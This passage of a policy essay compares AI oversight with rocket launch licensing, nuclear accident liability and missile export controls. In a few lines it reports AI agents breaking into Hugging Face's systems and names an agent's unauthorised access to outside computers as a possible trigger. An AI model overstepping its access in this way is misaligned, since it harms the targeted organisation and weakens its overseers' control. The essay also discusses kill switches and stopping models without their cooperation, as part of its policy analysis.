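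A bill from Senator Edward Markey would fill some of these gaps. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board with no regulatory duties that could demand evidence, publish its findings, and run a voluntary, anonymous near-miss reporting system. The board would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems and critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Hugging Face may not count as critical infrastructure, so Congress would need to broaden the board's remit to be sure it covers a similar incident. The idea has support in both parties, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

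The US has already tried a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration created in 2022 and partly modelled on the NTSB. Its 2024 report on a Chinese break-in at Microsoft sharply criticised the company. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Trump administration dismissed all the board's members in January 2025. A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish.

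Someone must also have the power to enforce an investigator's findings. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, the closest proposal to an order grounding aircraft. The FAA can specify a repair and then let the aircraft fly again. An AI agency could do the same for a security gap in a company's network, but nobody yet knows how to show that a model has lost a dangerous tendency.

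## Licensing rocket launches

The FAA certifies airliners and licenses private rocket launches, but it requires much less of rockets. An airliner has to carry its passengers safely, while a rocket may explode as long as its debris is very unlikely to hurt anyone outside it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the FAA's space office regulates public safety but not "mission assurance", the industry's term for whether the vehicle works. If a rocket fails to deliver a satellite, the launch company and its customer settle the loss between themselves.

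### From 17 agencies to one rulebook

According to the FAA's *Commercial Space Industry*, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole complained in the early 1980s that a company might need approval from as many as 17 agencies to launch a rocket. President Reagan put her department in charge in February 1984, and Congress confirmed this later that year in the Commercial Space Launch Act. The Act required the department to protect the public and to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches. Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission ten years earlier for combining these two jobs. The department's space office moved to the FAA in 1995 and still does both jobs.

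The FAA later wrote separate rules for different kinds of rocket. Its rules for single-use rockets largely copied the detailed safety standards of government launch sites. Its rules for reusable rockets were much less specific, because engineers had little experience with such rockets. Meredith, a witness before the House science committee, called the result a patchwork. The agency came to think that its rules for single-use rockets were too rigid and its rules for reusable ones too vague.

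In December 2020 the FAA issued a single replacement, Part 450, which has governed all launch licences since March 2026. Part 450 is mostly performance-based, meaning the FAA sets a result, such as a maximum level of risk, and the company chooses how to achieve it. The agency publishes methods it will accept, but a company can propose its own. One licence can cover many launches of the same rocket family from several sites.

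This freedom has made applications harder to judge. The FAA has 180 days to decide on an application, but that excludes consultations before the application and any time the agency pauses the review to wait for missing information. Dave Cavossa, president of an industry association, told Congress in 2024 that these consultations were "an endless back-and-forth process" that had lasted years for some companies. FAA officials blamed the delays on new vehicles and incomplete applications, and expected reviews to get faster with practice. By June 2025 the agency had decided nine applications under Part 450. It rejected one and missed the deadline for two of the licences it granted. It approved Blue Origin's large New Glenn rocket in 114 days.

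Caryn Schenewerk, a consultant who testified in 2023, explained that performance-based rules require a regulator with enough expertise to assess methods it has not seen before. The space office had 158 employees in August 2024. An AI regulator that let developers choose how to prove their models safe would need similar expertise and would have fewer established methods for comparison.

### How the FAA limits casualties

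Unlike the NRC's safety goals, the numerical limits in the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* are binding, and a launch company may not fly unless it meets them. The main one limits expected casualties among the public as a whole to 1 in 10,000 per launch. This means that if the same launch were repeated 10,000 times, it would kill or seriously injure no more than one person on average. The chance that any particular member of the public becomes a casualty may not exceed 1 in a million. To protect people in aircraft, the company must also mark off enough airspace to keep the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft at or below 1 in a million.

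The simplest version of the main calculation multiplies three numbers. Suppose that a rocket has a 5 percent chance of failing over an inhabited area, that its debris would be lethal across a total of 0.001 square kilometres, and that 2 people live in each square kilometre. The expected casualties are:

0.05 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

This launch just meets the limit. A real analysis repeats the calculation for each kind of failure at each stage of the flight, and adds the risks from toxic fuel and blast waves. Until 2016, the FAA limited the risks from debris, toxic fuel and blast waves to 30 in a million each for some rockets, so a launch could exceed the debris limit even if its total risk was low.

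Five percent would be optimistic for a new design. About a third of the rockets active since 2000 failed on their first flight, according to data that The Wall Street Journal obtained from a former space-insurance executive. A company with such a rocket does not have to make it more reliable, because it can fly over fewer people instead:

| Launch | Chance of failure | People per square kilometre | Expected casualties |
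|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| New rocket, same route | 33% | 2 | 1 in 1,500 |
| New rocket, emptier route | 33% | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 |

The limit for individuals stops a company from concentrating the danger on a few people. If the debris in the original example could land within an area of 50 square kilometres, 100 people would share the risk and each would face a risk of 1 in a million. If it could land only within 5 square kilometres, the total risk would still be 1 in 10,000, but each of the 10 people there would face a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the legal limit.

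Averages can also obscure rare disasters, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1 in 10 million chance of 1,000 casualties produce the same expected number. The FAA therefore applies another test that ignores how likely a failure is. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties once it happened, the company must be able to abort the flight or show that the rocket is reliable enough not to need that ability. In the original example, a failure would cause 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 expected casualties. The rocket meets the main limit but would still normally need an abort system, which typically destroys a rocket or cuts its engines when it strays too far off course.

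The FAA has licensed nearly 1,000 launches and reentries since 1989, according to its *The Star Power Behind a Commercial Space Launch License*, and none is known to have killed or seriously injured a member of the public. This is a good record, but it covers too few operations to confirm the risk calculations. If 1,000 operations each carried the maximum permitted risk, we would expect about 0.1 casualties in total. If the risk were ten times that, there would still be roughly a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

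### Expected casualties from an AI model

Altman, Victor, Hassabis and Amodei did not base their plans on launch licensing, so anyone applying it to AI has to work out the comparison themselves. The casualty formula is a good place to start, because no one has measured an equivalent of any of its three terms for the release of an AI model.

A new rocket's chance of failure can be estimated from the record of other new rockets, and its flight has a beginning and an end. An AI model may run for months in millions of conversations, and its chance of causing a disaster depends partly on who attacks it and how hard they try. Models also have no equivalent to the area of lethal debris, which is limited by a rocket's size and fuel. The harm from a model depends on what people do with it and how widely they copy it. A launch company can use a census to count the people under its route. A model's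 users are easy to count too, but the people at risk from an engineered virus or an attack on a power grid may never have used it.

The test that ignores the probability of failure is more promising. An AI regulator could assume that a model's safeguards had failed and ask how much harm the model could then do. Someone would still have to estimate that harm, but evaluators can investigate it by testing the model with its safeguards switched off. If the possible harm were large, the developer would need a reliable way to stop the model without relying on its cooperation.

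### The learning period

People aboard a commercial spacecraft get less protection than people on the ground. In 2004, the year of the first private crewed spaceflight, Congress barred the FAA from proposing most rules to protect those aboard. Companies must instead tell passengers in writing about the risks, the vehicle's safety record, and its lack of government certification. The FAA can still regulate a design feature or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or created a high risk of doing so. It can also regulate crew members whose work protects the public.

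Congress first set this "learning period" at eight years and has extended it several times, most recently in December 2024. It now ends on 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The National Space Society, which promotes space travel, argues that the period lets companies gather data, so officials don't have to guess which vehicles are safe when they write rules.

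That argument was reasonable in 2004, when engineers did not know which designs would succeed, but it is weaker now. The FAA said in 2023 that it was ready to begin work on a rule, and that a final rule would take about five years from the start of its advisory committee's work. Industry groups wanted to wait until companies had more shared knowledge and had agreed on voluntary standards. But Congress measures the learning period in years, while learning depends on flights and on what companies tell one another. By May 2025, companies had flown only 51 commercial missions with people aboard, and RAND warned that they might keep safety data from competitors. After the one fatal accident, the crash of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo in 2014, the NTSB did not recommend a new rule and the FAA did not issue one.

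Supporters of deferring AI rules make a similar argument, that early rules would burden a young industry and might aim at the wrong dangers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The three-year bar that Fiefia criticised was a shorter version of the same idea.

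The learning period is a poor precedent for such a broad pause. It applies to people who choose to board a spacecraft after reading about the danger, and launch law still fully protects everyone on the ground. A closer AI equivalent would let informed adults use an experimental model at their own risk but keep the rules on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would also let a regulator act after a serious near miss. The trigger would have to be broader than the FAA's, to cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which put nobody in physical danger. Because AI companies learn from huge numbers of uses, while spaceflight companies learn from a few flights a year, Congress could reasonably expect AI companies to learn faster and could require them to share the results.

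### Starship

SpaceX's Starship, the most powerful rocket ever built, has tested launch licensing more severely than any other rocket. SpaceX develops it by flying prototypes, accepting that some will fail, and fixing the faults it finds. Many AI companies improve their models in a similar way.

Starship's original licence covered only one launch. During that launch, on 20 April 2023, the engines broke up the concrete launch pad, and the rocket later tumbled out of control. Its abort system fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break apart. According to the FAA (2023), the investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more tests of the abort system. SpaceX had to apply to change its licence and prove that it had made the required corrections before it could fly Starship again.

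SpaceX led that investigation, as operators normally do after a launch failure. The FAA oversees the work and must approve the final report. This arrangement is faster than waiting for outsiders to learn how the rocket works, and the FAA can keep the rocket grounded in the meantime. But the company whose mistakes are in question does most of the fact-finding. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers for technical knowledge, but it writes its own conclusions.

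In September 2024, SpaceX complained that Starship's fifth flight had been ready since early August but that the FAA did not expect to approve it until late November. The agency replied that SpaceX had changed the rocket and its flight plan, and that the company's new data showed a sonic boom reaching a larger area. It approved the flight on 12 October, and SpaceX launched the next day. During the dispute, the FAA also proposed fines of $633,009 over two Falcon launches in 2023, for which SpaceX had allegedly used a control room and a fuel depot without approval. Elon Musk threatened to sue. The fines came to about 1 percent of the list price of one Falcon 9 launch, so the FAA's power to ground a rocket matters far more to SpaceX than fines do.

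A more dangerous failure came on 16 January 2025, when Starship exploded over the Caribbean on its seventh flight. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) identified 21 planes that seemed to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the danger zone, which stayed closed for 86 minutes. FAA records reviewed by The Wall Street Journal show that three aircraft carrying about 450 people crossed the zone, at least two of them after declaring fuel emergencies. All landed safely. Iberia, which operated one of the three, says its plane crossed after the debris had fallen, and SpaceX says it put no aircraft at risk. The FAA confirmed minor damage to one vehicle in the Turks and Caicos Islands, according to Via Satellite (2025).

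The records also show that the precautions fell short. The no-fly zones the FAA had prepared covered only US airspace with radar, leaving a gap over foreign territory. SpaceX did not immediately report the explosion on the official hotline, and controllers in Miami first heard about it from pilots who saw the debris. Two aircraft came so close that a controller had to intervene. The casualty formula counts debris, toxic fuel and blast, so it would not count a collision between two planes trying to avoid the debris.

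The FAA let SpaceX launch again on 6 March, while the investigation into January's Starship explosion was still open, because the company said it had taken 11 corrective actions (Roulette, 2025, *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes*). This Starship also exploded. Shepardson reported that investigators traced the failure to engine hardware, whereas the probable cause in January was unexpectedly strong vibration, so fixing the first fault did not prevent a different one.

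For the next flight, in May, the FAA closed more airspace in advance. Britain, which is responsible for the Turks and Caicos, asked the US for more information about safety measures and enough time to warn residents, according to ProPublica. The FAA also allowed SpaceX to launch Starship from Texas up to 25 times a year. Neither the agency nor the transportation secretary tried to suspend or revoke the licence after the explosions. In August the FAA suspended an expert panel's review of the danger from debris, saying it was already carrying out most of the panel's recommendations. The following January it warned airlines for the first time that launches could "significantly reduce safety", ProPublica reported.

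The FAA grounded Starship again in May 2026, after a booster crashed into the Gulf of Mexico instead of making the controlled landing SpaceX had planned. Nobody was hurt. The agency closed its review on 13 July, about seven weeks after the flight, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's next test flight* (2026).

Outsiders still cannot check where the debris from the 2025 explosions fell, which is one of their most important results. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) revealed that SpaceX used videos from cruise ships and a Club Med resort to help track debris from the January flight. But the FAA blacked out information about where the debris fell before releasing the company's report. Those locations would show whether the safety analysis had correctly predicted where the debris would land. Companies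 that investigate their own AI incidents should have to publish the equivalent information, unless it would help someone carry out an attack.

### A thousand launches a year

President Trump's executive order of 13 August 2025 told the transportation secretary to "reevaluate, amend or rescind" Part 450 and to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews (SpacePolicyOnline, *Trump Issues Executive Order on Commercial Space*, 2025). In July 2026 the FAA proposed waiving requirements for launch licences under 13 laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act (SpacePolicyOnline, *DOT Issues Proposed Rule to Waive Environmental Regulations for Space Launches*). The FAA relies on its power to waive requirements that are not needed to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. Earthjustice (2026), commenting for conservation groups, called the proposal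 illegal.

A national policy followed in August, with a target of more than 1,000 American launches and reentries a year by 2030. The FAA proposed five changes to Part 450 in October and three more in November. Most of the October changes would cut paperwork or simplify calculations. The November proposals are more serious and include rules on when a company may switch off a rocket's abort system during flight, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. The public had until 9 December to comment on the November proposals, and the agency plans a larger overhaul in 2027.

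These proposals appear to keep the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the limit applies to each launch, not each year. If every flight carried the maximum allowed risk, the 217 commercial launches that the US conducted in 2025 would cause one casualty every 46 years on average. A thousand flights a year would cause one every ten years, and the 10,000 launches and reentries that the government expects by 2035 would cause one every year. Most flights are probably much safer than the limit requires, but the total risk still grows with the number of flights. Under the AI limits that Wasil and his colleagues proposed, it would likewise grow with the number of models.

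### What AI regulators could borrow

The most useful idea in launch law is its focus on protecting outsiders. Satellite owners choose their own rockets and lose their satellites if they choose badly. An AI agency could likewise let customers decide whether a model writes good software, and use its limited staff to address dangers to everyone else. Anthropic's framework similarly concentrates on four catastrophic risks. But customers and outsiders are harder to separate in AI. A hospital that chooses a bad model may harm patients who had no say in the choice, so medical regulators would still have to protect them.

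Launch law also licenses an operation rather than a design. The FAA approves a rocket together with its route and the conditions for aborting the flight, so a rocket that is legal to fly over the ocean may be barred from flying over Houston. An AI developer can likewise move a dangerous experiment away from the public, for example by testing an agent's hacking skills on computers with no outside connection. A licence could specify how isolated the experiment must be and what would stop it automatically. The developer could be allowed to use less isolation after showing that its safeguards worked, much as a launch company can rely on a rocket's proven reliability.

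Launches are difficult to license because operations keep changing. Over five years the FAA received 17 applications for new licences and 179 requests to modify existing ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026). Six modifications to one licence took 10,747 hours of staff time, an average of nearly 1,800 hours each. AI developers change their systems far more often, which is another reason to let routine updates go ahead without review. Releasing an open-weight model is even harder to license because the developer cannot stop its use once it is published, whereas a rocket flight ends and the FAA can study what happened before allowing another.

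Small rockets offer a precedent for lighter rules. An amateur rocket needs no launch licence if it carries nobody, cannot climb above 150 kilometres, and has motors with a total impulse of no more than 889,600 newton-seconds. Total impulse is thrust multiplied by burning time, and the first stage of a Falcon 9 delivers over a thousand times that limit. The FAA divides amateur rockets into three classes. The smallest, including the models children fly, use at most 125 grams of propellant and need no individual approval if their owners fly them without endangering people or aircraft. Owners of larger ones must give the agency details in advance, keep spectators at a distance and get permission to use controlled airspace.

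A compute threshold for AI works in a similar way. Exempting students and small companies from licensing while still forbidding them to endanger others would be sensible, but a rocket motor's impulse is a much better guide to danger than computing power is. The same amount of computation will probably train a more capable AI model in 2030 than it does today, whereas a motor of the same impulse will carry a rocket no further. Small AI systems can also work together, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, while model rockets cannot combine to reach orbit. An exemption for small AI developers would therefore need regular review, and it should depend on a model's capabilities and the number of copies running together, as well as the computation used to train it.

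## Accident liability for reactors and rocket launches

In the 1950s no electricity company could have paid for the worst reactor accident, and no insurer would agree to cover it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. In 1988 it adopted a similar arrangement for commercial rocket launches.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Insurers usually base premiums on past losses, but in 1957 commercial reactors had almost no operating history. A government study that year, WASH-740, estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. American insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover per reactor, less than 1 percent of that damage. The Price-Anderson Act committed the government to cover up to another $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share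 with payments from reactor owners.

The Price-Anderson Act sends every claim to the reactor's owner, so victims don't have to prove which company was at fault, whether the owner, the designer or a valve maker. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Victims depend on this system because ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

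The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. There are 95 reactors in the pool:

95 × $158 million ≈ $15.0 billion

$15.0 billion + $0.5 billion = $15.5 billion

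A 5 percent surcharge on the owners can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that, and the Act does not say where the money would come from. This is how the cost of an accident at one reactor would divide up, including the surcharge where necessary:

| Damage to the public | Site's insurers | All reactor owners | Left to Congress |
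|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | nothing | nothing |
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | nothing |
| $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| $90 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $73.7 billion |

Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The annual limit protects owners from sudden ruin but could delay compensation to victims.

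Reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the shared pool. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a NuScale plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, which would need one policy of at most $74 million. The government would pay for damage above the policy, up to a total of $560 million.

### Claims and the hidden subsidy

The largest payments so far followed the accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers had $140 million available, and their adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. Claims and legal costs totaled about $71 million when the last case ended in 2003. No accident has yet cost the public more than a site's private insurance would cover.

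The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, has said that the industry provides this protection "at no cost to the public or the government", according to World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted*. That is roughly true of the money spent so far, but the public also bears the risk of a much larger accident, and reactor owners pay nothing in return.

The value of this subsidy depends mostly on how often such accidents happen. Suppose an accident does $90 billion of damage, leaving about $74 billion uncovered. The subsidy is worth $740,000 per reactor per year if this happens once in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation, and $7.4 million if it happens once in 10,000 years. Published estimates vary even more. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) calculated about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine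 Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked their method and got $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated only about $600,000.

### Insurance for launches

Under the U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, a launch company must buy insurance or show that it can pay for losses up to the "maximum probable loss". The FAA calculates this amount separately for each licence. For harm to the public, the FAA counts losses with at least a 1 in 10 million chance, and the law caps the required cover at $500 million. The company also insures government property at the launch site.

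The government may pay claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* explains that it can pay only if Congress provides the money. The launch company, its customer and their contractors also sign waivers agreeing not to sue one another over damage to their own property, but the public can still sue.

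No licensed launch is known to have caused damage large enough for the government to pay, so the calculation of maximum probable loss has never been tested in practice. *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has at times called the FAA's method outdated. For more than 20 years, the FAA had valued each casualty at $3 million without adjusting for inflation.

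Supporters of launch indemnification argue that American companies need it because some foreign competitors have unlimited cover from their governments. Congress had already extended it four times by 2004 (*Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years*, Satellite Today, 2004), and it now runs until September 2028 (SpaceNews). The Price-Anderson Act was also temporary at first, and Congress has extended it to 2065. Temporary protection for AI developers could easily last as long.

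### Whether a cap makes companies careless

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a reactor that fails pays no more per reactor into the shared pool than any other owner, or about 1 percent of a $15 billion assessment for each reactor it owns. This gives it little financial reason to prevent harm to the public beyond what its own insurance covers. It still has reason to be careful, because it would lose a reactor worth billions and have to clean up the site. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring separate insurance for the cleanup, now at least $1.06 billion per site. NRC inspections and INPO visits also encourage owners to be careful.

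Removing the cap might not make companies much more careful, because bankruptcy also limits what they pay. A utility worth $5 billion can't pay $90 billion in damages, even if the law requires it. A shared pool lets victims collect far more than they could from that utility alone.

Japanese law makes reactor operators liable without limit, yet they built more than 50 reactors, which is good evidence that an industry can grow without capped liability. But unlimited liability did not prevent the Fukushima accident in 2011. The damage has exceeded $90 billion, and the government had to provide money because the plant's owner could not pay for it. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at about $48 billion.

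Investors worry about liability even where it is capped. Japanese institutions were due to help finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but feared they might have to pay for a meltdown. The US Commerce Department assured them that they would not, but only verbally, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report.

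American courts also disagree about whether a company that followed federal safety rules can still be liable. Three federal appeals courts treat compliance as a defence, while a fourth lets victims rely on state standards. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to settle the question, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). Congress should settle it in advance for AI, because if passing a required test protected developers from lawsuits, they would have less reason to look for dangers the test misses.

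### Trout's proposals for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) is the most direct attempt to apply the nuclear scheme to AI. Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer of the frontier model would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and no other party would be liable. The developer's liability would be capped, and Trout suggested that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would not make developers more careful. Developers would also have to carry insurance, which would turn an uncertain future loss into a yearly premium.

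That paper dealt with losses that insurers could cover. For larger ones, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed a government programme that charges developers a fee for each training run. The government's old nuclear fees depended on a plant's power output, so an owner could not lower them by running the plant more safely. Trout wanted fees to depend on risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays more for answers that turn out more common than respondents predicted. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if most others do. But the scoring would not reveal a mistake that the experts honestly share.

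The law professor Gabriel Weil prefers to use the courts. If a small accident showed that a developer had also risked an uninsurable disaster, a jury could add punitive damages for that larger risk, so developers would pay for some dangers before the disaster happened. Trout objects that juries would have to guess the size of the risk, and that developers might spend more on lawyers instead of safety.

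Trout, like many scholars, had worried mainly that AI companies could not pay for the harm they caused. But in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) found that the largest technology companies could easily survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. By December 2025 he put more weight on other reasons for insurance: overconfident founders, the race for customers, and the damage one company's accident could do to the whole industry's reputation. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund this research.

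Trout recommended that Congress require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes. A developer could not meet the requirement with its own insurance company, because that company would have little reason to challenge its parent. He would prefer the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its customers, and lend it engineers. If they refused, the government could make commercial insurers form a pool.

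### What insurers will cover

Insurers already cover some smaller AI losses. Munich Re, Chubb and start-ups such as Armilla sell policies that specifically cover AI, and many older policies probably cover AI losses without mentioning AI. Other insurers are withdrawing. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI threats into those that policies expressly cover, those they may cover without mentioning them, and those they exclude.

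Catastrophes mostly belong to the last group. Trout reports that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers told him that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year, and that few would sell much more than $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.2 percent of the limit.

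The high price partly reflects a lack of data, though Trout argues that insurers can price a known danger even with little data. Life insurers had pandemic models and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while many property insurers had not realised that their policies exposed them to pandemic risk. AI insurers could make the same mistake as the property insurers if several developers' models shared an unknown weakness.

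### The argument for delaying share offerings

In October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation near $2 trillion. An opinion essay in Common Dreams that month argued that Congress should establish licensing, independent testing, liability and compensation funds for frontier AI before the sale. Reuters had reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

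The essay begins with limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. It argues that the public accepts this privilege because insurance, regulation or compensation deals with the harm companies do to others. Since nobody could compensate the victims of an existential disaster, the essay concludes that regulation has to come first. It proposes that the new Congress make a federal licence a condition of any public offering by a frontier developer. The licence would require insurance scaled to plausible harms and let officials pause training. Executives who ignored safety findings would be personally liable, and insurance could not cover that liability.

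The essay makes a good point about timing. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. Once pension funds own the shares, millions of people will also have a financial reason to oppose a pause. But delaying the share sale would not stop a developer from training models with private money, and private shareholders have limited liability too. Selling shares could even leave a company better able to pay for an accident. Licensing training would therefore address the danger more directly than licensing share sales. The essay's proposal goes partway towards this, since it would also license frontier work at companies that are already public, such as Alphabet and Microsoft.

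### Applying the nuclear scheme to AI developers

Investigators can usually trace a radioactive release to one plant, but harm from AI may involve several developers' models. A criminal might use one company's model to write fraudulent messages and another's to move the money, and each developer could blame the other. Making developers liable instead of users, as Trout suggests, would not settle which developer should pay. Nuclear claims can also fail because plaintiffs cannot prove what caused their injuries. About 2,000 people who lived near Three Mile Island sued over illnesses, but they lost because they lacked acceptable evidence that they had received enough radiation to make them ill.

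Lawyers would also argue about how to define an insurable "AI incident", as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts. They could disagree, for example, about whether the break-in at Hugging Face "easily could have" led to a catastrophe. A law could instead list specific triggers, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to outside computers, but any list would miss new kinds of accident.

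The shared pool would be harder to build with so few developers. If six of them each paid $158 million, they would raise less than $1 billion. To match the reactor owners' $15 billion, each would have to pay $2.5 billion. The largest could afford this, but an AI disaster might drive away their customers and investors just when they had to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) therefore recommends a government layer above the private ones, with security and transparency requirements in return. It also notes that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest profit. But this shows only that no very expensive accident has happened yet.

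An open-weight model may have thousands of users and no operator who can insure them all. Congress could make the developer buy insurance before publishing the model, but the insurer could not limit the model's use if a danger appeared later. Holding developers strictly liable for every later use would probably stop most companies from publishing capable models. If users were liable instead, the person responsible would often be impossible to identify or unable to pay the victims.

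Sharing the cost of accidents might give AI developers a reason to check one another's safety, but reactor owners were slow to respond to this incentive. Trout notes that they had been liable for one another's accidents since 1975 but created an effective system of self-regulation only after Three Mile Island in 1979. They owed nothing until an accident happened, so they could easily ignore the risk. Today the utilities' own mutual insures only members of INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body. An AI mutual could similarly require developers to pass an inspection before it insured them, and charge more for poor security, but its inspectors would have to keep each member's training methods secret from the others.

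## Export controls on missiles, satellites and AI models

Launch licences and insurance address the risk that a rocket fails. Governments also restrict exports of rockets, rocket parts and the knowledge needed to build them, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit may also be able to carry a warhead to another continent. The US has applied similar restrictions to communications satellites, AI chips and, in June 2026, two of Anthropic's models.

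### Why governments treat rockets as weapons

A space launcher and a long-range missile both need powerful engines, light fuel tanks, accurate guidance and stages that separate cleanly. The missile also needs a warhead and a heat shield to protect it during reentry. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 on a modified intercontinental missile, and the US put John Glenn into orbit on another in 1962. India did the reverse, launching a satellite with its SLV-3 rocket in 1980 and then using that rocket's first stage in the Agni missile, which it first tested in 1989.

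Seven Western countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Members agree on export guidelines and apply them through their own laws, without a treaty or inspectors. The strictest guidelines cover any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders took 500 kg as the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km as a distance that would matter even in a small region. Under these guidelines, members should almost always refuse to export such rockets and drones or their main parts, and should never export a factory for making them.

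The Missile Technology Control Regime places its strictest controls on missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A rocket can fly further with a lighter load, so officials have to consider what it could do and not just what the seller advertises. Sellers still design missiles to stay under the limits, and Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander as carrying 480 kg for 280 km.

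The regime has helped stop some programmes. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under American pressure. But members could not stop North Korea, which never joined, from selling missiles to Iran and Pakistan.

Export controls can also delay civilian programmes with little benefit to security. In 1991 a Russian agency agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. The US imposed sanctions on both sides, and in 1993 Russia agreed to supply only finished engines. India developed its own and first flew one successfully in January 2014. The sanctions probably delayed India's space programme by many years. They did little for security because the fuel has to stay extremely cold, which makes such engines impractical for a missile that must be ready to launch at short notice.

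The US State Department licenses weapons exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which include a munitions list. The Commerce Department licenses exports of civilian goods with possible military uses, usually on easier terms. Under both sets of rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national inside the US counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

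In 2009, a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for violating export controls by letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with data from an Air Force drone project. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign nationals under these rules, but most people on student or work visas do.

### Communications satellites and the munitions list

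From the late 1980s, the US let companies launch American satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheap. By 1996 President Clinton had moved commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Chinese rockets carrying satellites built by the American companies Hughes and Loral failed in 1995 and 1996. Insurers wanted an explanation before covering more launches, so engineers from the companies helped work out what had gone wrong. Loral gave the Chinese a copy of a review committee's findings without a licence.

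A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that Loral and Hughes had illegally passed on knowledge that could make Chinese missiles more reliable. Scholars at Stanford replied in December 1999 that the committee had made factual errors and drawn conclusions its evidence did not support. Loral settled the government's civil case for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled theirs for $32 million in 2003.

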